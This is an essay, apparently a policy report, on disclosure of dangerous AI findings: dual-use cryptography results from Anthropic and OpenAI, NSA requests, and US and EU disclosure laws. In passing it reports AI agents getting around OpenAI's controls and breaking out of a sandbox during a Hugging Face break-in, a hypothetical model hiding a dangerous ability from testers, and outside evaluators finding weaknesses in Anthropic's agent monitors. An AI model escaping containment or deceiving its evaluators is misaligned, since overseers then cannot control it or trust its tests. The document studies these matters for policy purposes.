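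Protecting firms that report dangers early reduces the legal risk of reporting. In American courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, because companies might then hesitate to make repairs. A law could similarly stop plaintiffs from using a prompt report of an AI danger as evidence of fault. It shouldn't excuse the harm itself, or a firm could escape responsibility for a dangerous product by announcing the danger. The protection would also have to end if the firm knew about the problem and did nothing.

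If outsiders do the research, the public depends less on a firm's willingness to do it. Meta's settlement requires an independent auditor with access to the company's staff, raw data and internal documents, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The auditor will check whether Meta is carrying out the settlement and can report concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. But Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), but parents may have no way to check those statements.

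Giving academics access can produce public results, as the 2020 election project did. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged its studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he told Tech Policy Press that it was not a model for future work, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". Although Meta had no veto over their findings, it could decide whether to allow another project.

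Meta has since tried a design that gives it less control. In a pilot with the nonprofit Center for Open Science, it shares some Instagram data with researchers studying young people's well-being but does not choose the researchers or their questions, according to Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue*. The pilot uses registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone knows the result, which makes an unwelcome finding harder to suppress. An AI firm could offer similar access to its models and usage records. Outsiders can already test a released model without the firm's help, but to study an unreleased one they need the firm's cooperation or a law requiring access.

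## What if publishing a finding is itself dangerous?

Some findings, which researchers call dual-use, help attackers as well as defenders. If an AI firm discovers a flaw in the encryption that banks rely on, banks can use the details to work out what to replace, but criminals can also use them to plan attacks. By contrast, nobody can use a survey of unhappy teenagers or a table of car crashes as a weapon, though either may embarrass a company. The usual reason for disclosing evidence of danger is that people need it to protect themselves, but disclosing a dual-use finding may put the same people at risk.

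### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed judging such cases by comparing how much a publication would help attackers cause harm with how much it would help others prevent it. The result depends mainly on five questions.

1. Would attackers have learned it anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another?
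2. Can attackers use it? One paper may contain everything they need, while another is useless without expensive equipment and years of training.
3. Would defenders have learned it anyway, and how many more people would work on the problem if they read about it?
4. Does an effective fix exist?
5. How quickly and cheaply can the fix reach everyone who needs it?

Publishing a dangerous finding most helps people who can use it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A foreign intelligence agency may already have it, and a petty criminal may not understand it. Who benefits also depends on what the researcher releases. A general idea mostly helps experts, finished code helps less skilled people, and a trained model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train one. A researcher can therefore publish the idea and hold back the code.

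Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by scientists, that there is no point in withholding a result that somebody else will soon publish. They object that everyone in a field could use this excuse, and suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. This is sensible advice for a community that can agree on a rule, but less helpful to a firm whose foreign rival may publish next month whatever the firm does.

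The framework covers only deliberate misuse, and only the effect of publication on security. A result that slightly helps attackers may still be worth publishing if it also helps doctors treat a disease.

The fourth and fifth questions explain why fields have different habits. Telling the developer first and the public later suits software, because a fix can often reach every user over the internet within weeks. In 2003 a computer security researcher applied the same habit to door locks. He published a way for someone with one ordinary key to work out a building's master key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the locks. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better protection against a nuclear attack.

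Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. Attacks that use AI often exploit human habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. But the conclusion was about the field as a whole, and the software industry's disclosure practices still make sense for the many ordinary software bugs that AI models now find.

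In February 2019 OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but held back the larger ones. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the software industry's term. That August two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the model, to show that withholding it was futile. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

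GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and the caution now looks excessive. The delay also did little to serve its purpose, because there was no patch to install in the meantime and two students could copy the model within six months. In 2020 OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to the model instead. From then on, OpenAI had a commercial reason for secrecy as well as its stated concern for safety, which made its motives harder to judge.

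### Patching software and replacing mathematics

Many flaws in encryption are programming mistakes, which the maker can correct. A flaw in the underlying mathematics is much harder to deal with. An encryption method depends on a mathematical problem that should be too hard to solve without the key. If the problem turns out to be easier than people thought, better code doesn't help, and everyone using the method has to switch to one based on a different problem.

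Switching takes years. Applications and devices often contain their own encryption, so an organisation has to find and update each one separately, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. US federal agencies must switch their most important systems by the end of 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption, and the rest by 2035. The National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some equipment may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Switching also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied and stored in the hope of reading them later.

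Suppose a method takes five years to replace, and attackers will discover a flaw in it on their own in three. If nobody warns the public, people will start replacing it only after the attacks begin.

| What the discoverer does | Attackers know the flaw from | Replacement finishes in | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the flaw in full | Year 0 | Year 5 | 5 |
| Tells nobody | Year 3 | Year 8 | 5 |
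| Urges replacement but withholds the flaw | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 |

Full publication and silence are equally bad in this example, and a warning without details is much better. The warning might encourage attackers to look for the flaw, but even if they found it a year sooner, people would be exposed for only three years. People may respond more slowly to an unexplained warning than to a published proof, but full publication would be better only if it cut the replacement time from five years to less than two.

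### Anthropic's July findings

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two results that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. Both were fairly easy cases for the framework.

The first concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which is a way to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if engineers can build them large enough. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years as a candidate for a US government standard. In about 60 hours, and at a cost of roughly $100,000, Mythos found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. Doubling the keys would restore the security but remove much of the reason to choose HAWK.

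The second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version Mythos studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full cipher is. Mythos sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack remains completely impractical, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

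Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June and gave copies to the US government and companies before publishing. Nobody was using HAWK, so criminals had nothing to attack, and the standards agency could still change or reject it. Publication therefore helped defenders and did almost no harm.

The delay also gave Anthropic time to check the work. Mythos found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. A firm that announced every apparent break immediately would cause many false alarms.

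Anthropic expected harder cases. In the same post, it asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected systems in use, and said that universities, governments and industry would all have to help answer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the Trump administration had already been discussing the subject privately since the summer.

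### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices with a particular structure. One paper describes how a quantum computer could solve some of these problems faster than before, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the result "a limited signal" that weaknesses might turn up later. The other three papers made the company more confident about lattices without that structure.

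A new panel of 21 outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had seen the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) agreed that the attack was far from practical, though the panel expected other researchers to improve it. The panel advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods far more easily.

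Anthropic had sent the papers to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before the secrecy could end. The secret lasted about nine days, judging by the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the labs were withholding major cryptographic results. The next day the journal Nature asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend people were worrying about RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method that the papers didn't break. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted its title in scrambled form, and somebody had unscrambled it by the following morning.

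Some critics blamed Anthropic for the alarm. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy "shameful", since the result threatened nobody. But Anthropic had good reason to let outsiders check whether they could turn the theory into a practical attack, and two weeks is a short delay when replacing an encryption method takes years. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) instead blamed the commentators who wouldn't wait for the papers.

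The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. He asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people that cryptocurrencies, for example, were safe. The company could have said earlier that it knew of no practical threat from these results, without telling attackers anything useful. But if a firm reassures the public about every harmless finding, people will notice when it doesn't and may infer that it has found something dangerous, much as customers may assume the worst about a seller who hides a test result.

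### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On 2 December the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI discoveries affected some cryptography already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agencies did not identify the discoveries or the affected methods, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*.

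On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic explained in a joint statement that the government's warning was about weaknesses their researchers had separately discovered in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards. Many people had assumed that the warning was about the lattice papers, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the two on the day of the warning.

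The confusion could have done harm. The lattice papers are a reason to be slightly less confident in the new standards, while the unpublished weaknesses are a reason to abandon the old methods sooner. Someone who thought the warning was about lattices might have waited for better standards and spent longer using the old methods, which the labs had found to be weak.

| Finding | Does it affect systems in use? | Who heard first? | What has the public seen? |
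|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No, HAWK was only a proposal | HAWK's designers, the US government, companies | Full paper |
| Seven-round AES, July | No, only a weakened version | The US government, companies | Full paper |
| Lattices, November | Not in practice, at the sizes people use | Outside cryptographers, the US government | Full papers |
| Undisclosed weaknesses | Yes, but with no immediate threat, according to the firms | The US government | Confirmation that they exist |

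OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. This is some evidence that they believe their warning.

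Outsiders have little information about the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed it and called it "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody can check this without the dates, which the companies are withholding. Exact dates might show foreign rivals how quickly a good model can find such flaws. They might also show that a firm waited too long, so an independent official should see them even if the public can't.

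Defenders' precautions can also hint at a weakness. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common encryption standard. They may simply have been preparing for quantum computers, but anyone looking for the undisclosed weaknesses could take the announcement as a reason to examine P-256.

### Should the research itself stop?

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. VandeHei reported that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

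It isn't clear how far the companies complied. Reuters reported that three of them had paused, while VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was uncertain whether all had. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this to mean that the tests were continuing. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company could have paused in the autumn and resumed by December.

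Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argues that governments should keep these two requests apart. She supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, because people need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Fortune disclosed beside her article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cited her argument in their statement, also have an interest in avoiding a pause.

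The NSA's fear of theft is the best reply to Goldwasser. Someone can steal a finding even if a company keeps it secret, a risk the company would avoid by not looking for it in the first place. If Chinese researchers are far behind, American labs that look for flaws may be finding ones that China could steal but would not soon have found itself.

But a pause also has a drawback, because a government can't warn people about a flaw it doesn't know exists. The best option in the earlier table, a warning without details, is possible only if a defender finds the flaw first. A pause would therefore make sense mainly if theft were likely and independent discovery were unlikely. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, although the companies didn't say they had found the same ones, and few rivals have models as strong. Better security at the labs would reduce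 the risk of theft without stopping defenders from finding flaws.

History partly supports the view that nobody can monopolise mathematics for long. British intelligence researchers secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which secure websites rely on, between 1970 and 1974. American academics had rediscovered and published them by 1977. Other secrets have lasted much longer. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to analyse ciphers and, after talking to the NSA, kept it to themselves. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. Nobody could have predicted which secret would last longer, and AI will probably shorten the time such secrets last by making discoveries easier.

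Some information from this research would be safe to publish even now. CIRG urged AI labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. An attacker learns little from a failed attack except where not to look, but a cryptographer choosing between two methods would want to know that a strong model had attacked one of them for months without success. As with drug trials, firms would have to report failures consistently, or people would hear only about the surprising successes.

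The new safeguards on AI models can also hinder honest cryptographers, who test encryption by trying to break it. If the models on sale refuse to help them, much of this work will move inside the companies that own the models, unless those companies give trusted outsiders special access.

### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The NSA has tried before to limit what civilians publish. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing cryptography papers might break export laws. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped mailing copies of their paper on RSA, now one of the most widely used encryption methods, while lawyers considered the risk. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, which meant he could go to prison for discussing his own invention. It withdrew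 the order about two months later, after protests.

The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse them. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented because he thought even voluntary review threatened academic freedom. Many researchers took part, and the NSA seldom objected.

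The government had more power over exports. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Customs officials investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, but prosecutors never charged him. The State Department let people export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk with the same code.

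Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the government's licensing rules violated freedom of speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that decision, so it set no binding precedent. The government loosened most of the rules in 2000.

Export controls also did lasting damage. To comply, American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted it, and that attackers could use it against people whose software supported much stronger encryption.

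These disputes are only partly comparable with the events of 2026. The export rules held back tools that protect people, so they mostly hurt defenders, while the undisclosed findings are weaknesses that attackers could use. Secrecy is also more practical now, at least for a while, because a handful of companies own the strongest models, whereas in 1980 the NSA had to persuade professors all over the country.

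Cooperation may also be less voluntary today. A professor who ignored the NSA's advice in 1981 risked very little. But VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei names no model or official, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this. If the report is true, a company has a strong reason to agree when the NSA asks for a pause, because the NSA may soon examine its next product.

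Reuters has also reported proposals that involve security clearances and a first look for the agency. In the United States, clearance holders promise to protect classified information for life, and some must submit later writing for official review. A scientist who accepted a clearance to work on these findings might therefore lose some freedom to publish, even after moving to a university.

### Who should decide?

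In the comparisons with rocket and drug makers, a firm chooses what to publish unless a law requires disclosure. When a finding is dual-use, a government may also want to stop the firm from publishing it. If a firm says nothing about a weakness, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a problem, protecting the public or obeying an official request.

Reporting a finding to an authority is a good start. Chemical and rocket companies already send officials evidence that the public never sees, and OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same without a law requiring it. But officials can misuse what they learn. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, so it may want to exploit a flaw instead of getting it fixed. It knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. Somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April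 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and in May criminals used the tool in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

The NSA acted differently in December 2026. Within months of hearing about the problem, it told people to replace weak cryptography. Even so, an agency that can benefit from keeping a flaw secret, or a company whose sales may depend on it, shouldn't make that decision alone. Independent cryptographers could review such decisions in confidence, as CIRG's members did with the lattice papers. Elected politicians also need to know enough to question the agency. Hours before the lattice papers came out, two Democratic members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with the companies and government experts.

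Secrecy about a flaw also needs an end date, or at least a review date. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a bug before they publish. A flaw in mathematics may need years, and when to publish depends on how many important systems have switched. Until then, officials could publish short, dated updates on what people should replace, who is reviewing the secrecy and when they will review it again. Attackers already know from the 2 December warning that a weakness exists, so these updates would tell them very little more.

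## What must frontier AI firms disclose today, and what would proposals add?

No AI law required OpenAI and Anthropic to tell the US government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The AI laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed deal mainly with disasters that a firm's own models might cause. They require firms to publish plans and summaries and to report some incidents, but rarely to publish a study.

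### California

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue.

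A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover how the firm decides that a model has become dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

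A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. Most of the report is basic information, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, which would break the law today if the model were above the computing threshold.

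A firm doesn't have to produce this report for a model that only its own staff use. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

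A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

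It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would count. Nobody was hurt and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and the exception for tests might not help the company because ExploitGym measured hacking, not deception. But its lawyers could argue that the agents broke out of the sandbox without deceiving anyone. NHTSA's crash triggers leave much less room for such arguments.

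SB 53 lets firms redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Firms must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They make these redactions themselves, and the law sets up no procedure for the public to challenge them.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the firm's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but it doesn't cover reports to journalists.

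### What New York and Illinois add

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was too vague, and the state rewrote it to match California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The definitions and main documents in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly the same as California's, but firms get less time to report an incident. A developer has 72 hours after it decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger matters because a firm may have the evidence before anyone draws the conclusion, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in came to light.

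Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and pay for the office's work. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The most important difference may be that the office can add rules on what firms must report or publish, without another vote in the legislature, if it decides that this would help safety and transparency.

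Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Registration begins in January 2027, and audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each firm it covers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the firm or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the firm may forbid taking notes or removing copies. The firm then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The public will therefore see the auditor's verdict, which it would not under Google's proposal for federal audits.

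The audit checks only whether the firm has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. State officials appear to receive only the redacted report, so they may know little more than the public about what the firm took out.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than the American laws do, and its disclosure rules also cover information about methods. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

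The Commission's AI Office receives the fullest information. Developers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, including evaluation results, and provide it on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. A standard form covers the model's architecture, size and training methods, along with the reasons for choosing them, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

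Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of documents, which should tell them enough to use it properly and meet their own legal duties. The public gets a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. (A separate California law, AB 2013, also requires a public account of training data.)

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Firms can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Marietje Schaake, the critic of corporate secrecy, chaired one of the groups that drafted it.

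A firm that signs the code sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The public gets summaries of these only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Signing is optional: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A firm that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

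### Three findings at one firm

Suppose a large frontier developer makes three discoveries in one month. Its engineers find a training method that needs 60% less computing power. Its safety team finds that the company's best model hides a dangerous ability from testers in 12% of test runs. Its economists find that businesses using the model have cut their customer-service staff by 15%.

None of the three state laws requires the firm to tell anyone about the training method. The method could even exempt the firm's next model from those laws. If the old recipe took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the new one would take 0.8 × 10²⁶, so the model would fall below the threshold even if it was just as capable. The firm would not have to issue a transparency report for it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, which may eventually close this gap.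 The model would still be far above Europe's threshold. The AI Office could ask how the firm had trained it, but only the office would see the answer.

Disclosure requirements for the deception study depend on when and why the firm ran it. If it was part of the risk assessment for a model about to be released, all three states require a summary of the result in the transparency report. If the firm ran it after the release, it could wait to disclose the result until it released another model or substantially changed this one, and even then the study might not belong to that model's assessment. If the study concerned risks from internal use, the firm would send state officials a summary in confidence. The deception would not count as a critical safety incident, because it happened in a test designed to reveal it.

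The exception for tests is useful because without it, a safety team would have to report an incident every time it deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and the firm might run fewer such tests. But the law requires summaries only of assessments made under the firm's own framework, so the firm also decides which studies belong to its risk assessment and can leave the rest unpublished. Saying nothing about those studies would usually be legal. Claiming that its model never deceived testers would be risky, because all three laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

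A signatory to the European code would have to take the deception result into account in its report to the AI Office, since losing control of a model is one of the risks the code lists. It would also have to update the report if the result undermined its earlier conclusion that the model was acceptably safe.

No American frontier AI law covers research on job losses, because losing a job isn't an injury or property damage and doesn't result from a single incident. The European code lists economic security among the wider risks that signatories should consider, but each firm decides whether job losses are serious enough to count. OpenAI reportedly hesitated to publish this kind of economic research, and no state frontier law would have required it to. New York asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation played a part, but the duty to answer falls on AI firms' customers.

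| Law | Cheaper training method | Model deceives testers | Customers cut jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Public summary by the model's release, or confidential summary about every three months if it concerns internal use | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (2027) | No | Same as California, unless officials add rules | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2027, audits from 2028) | No | Same as California, and an auditor may see the study | No |
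| EU AI Act and code | To the AI Office on request, once a model that uses it is on the EU market | To the AI Office in the model's report; public summary at most | To the AI Office, if the firm judges it a systemic risk |

Even where disclosure is required, the public receives only a summary of the study. None of the American laws requires a firm to publish its test questions or say how many times it ran a test. Nor does a firm have to register its tests in advance, as sponsors of drug trials must. A reader of the transparency report might learn that the firm "tested for deception and found a moderate level of concern" without seeing the 12% figure.

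### Can a firm comply on paper?

Critics worry that published frameworks will become a formality. A firm that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise little, and in vague terms. It may also remove a safeguard from its framework if the safeguard proves too expensive, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York, unlike California, requires firms to describe their methods "in detail", but firms could still write long documents that are vague.

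An early dispute under California's SB 53 shows how a firm can end up interpreting safety rules it wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework promised extra safeguards for models with hacking abilities as strong as this one's, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

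But the Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published the framework. A firm that broke its framework risked bad publicity when frameworks were voluntary, but now it risks a lawsuit, in which a judge can decide what an ambiguous promise meant. Illinois's auditors should also find broken promises that outsiders can't see. The objection is therefore a good reason to require specific commitments, but a weak reason to abolish the frameworks.

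There is little other public evidence about compliance in 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish summaries of the incidents it reviews until January 2027. New York's equivalent reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All of these reports will combine incidents and leave out firms' names. Only a few firms are large enough for the main duties to apply, and a total of zero would be hard to interpret, since it might mean that no incidents occurred or that firms didn't report them.

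### What firms could say about internal models

SB 53 requires summaries about internal use but doesn't specify what they should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions that firms could answer in these summaries. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside a firm, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can also use it.

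Some of the questions are about facts that few firms now publish, such as how long models work without a person steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the firm has tried to get the model to fool its monitors and whether it succeeded. Answering the last question would probably reveal the deception study, whether or not the firm planned to release the model. None of the 15 questions covers the training method or customers' jobs.

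Such disclosures could help competitors. If a firm reported a sudden jump in the share of its computing power used by internal models, rivals might guess that it was automating its research and rush to do the same. News of a new model family could reveal a training run months before release. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that firms publish only general summaries, delay some facts, and give exact figures to regulators or to outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements. They also suggest repeating the main capability tests after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

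Answering the questions would take a firm little work, because it already has most of the information. The proposal's weakness is that the firm would still be reporting on itself. Even a truthful answer, such as "humans review 80% of changes", wouldn't show whether the reviewers read the code carefully or just clicked "approve".

### Assessors inside the firm

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside firms, with roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. The evaluators could test a firm's monitoring systems, talk to its staff and read its incident reports. The United States already stations inspectors in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses.

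Two AI firms have tried hosting outside evaluators. In March 2026 one employee of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators.

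Charnock and colleagues describe four options for what the public learns:

- nothing at all
- a statement that the assessment took place
- a summary report
- a detailed report

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any advice the firm hasn't followed. The firm could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. The evaluators would keep control of the text and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. In METR's earlier assessment of four companies, by contrast, the companies decided what to redact.

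This proposal would reveal more about risk than the others here, but it would also burden firms the most. Evaluators who spend months in an office will overhear things, probably including the cheaper training method. A firm could supervise them, keep them away from unrelated teams and make them wait before joining a competitor, but they would still know what they had overheard. The firm's staff would also lose time, and its lawyers would worry about what an evaluator might have to tell a court.

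The arrangement is voluntary, which matters more than any of these drawbacks. A firm that disliked a quarterly report could decline to renew the agreement, so an evaluator who wants to stay has some reason to soften its criticism. Michael Wagner's complaint about Meta's election project would apply here too. An Illinois auditor has a narrower job, but the law requires the firm to have one.

### A register of what a firm withholds

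*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels, so a laboratory wouldn't have to choose between publishing everything and nothing. It also proposes a register of withheld evidence, which would work much like the registry of drug trials.

The register would help most with the deception study. Outsiders might not see the 12% figure, but they would know that a study existed and could ask about it. The register would reveal almost nothing about methods and would cost little to keep. Its main drawback is that it could hurt a firm's reputation, because people tend to be suspicious of withheld studies, though that suspicion may also push the firm to publish.

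Keivan Navaie, who wrote the proposal, also checked ten published AI safety papers for good scientific practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one met his standard for transparency, and none mentioned an independent check of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and the sample is small, so the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as about 28%. Even that would be low for research that people may rely on to decide whether a model is safe.

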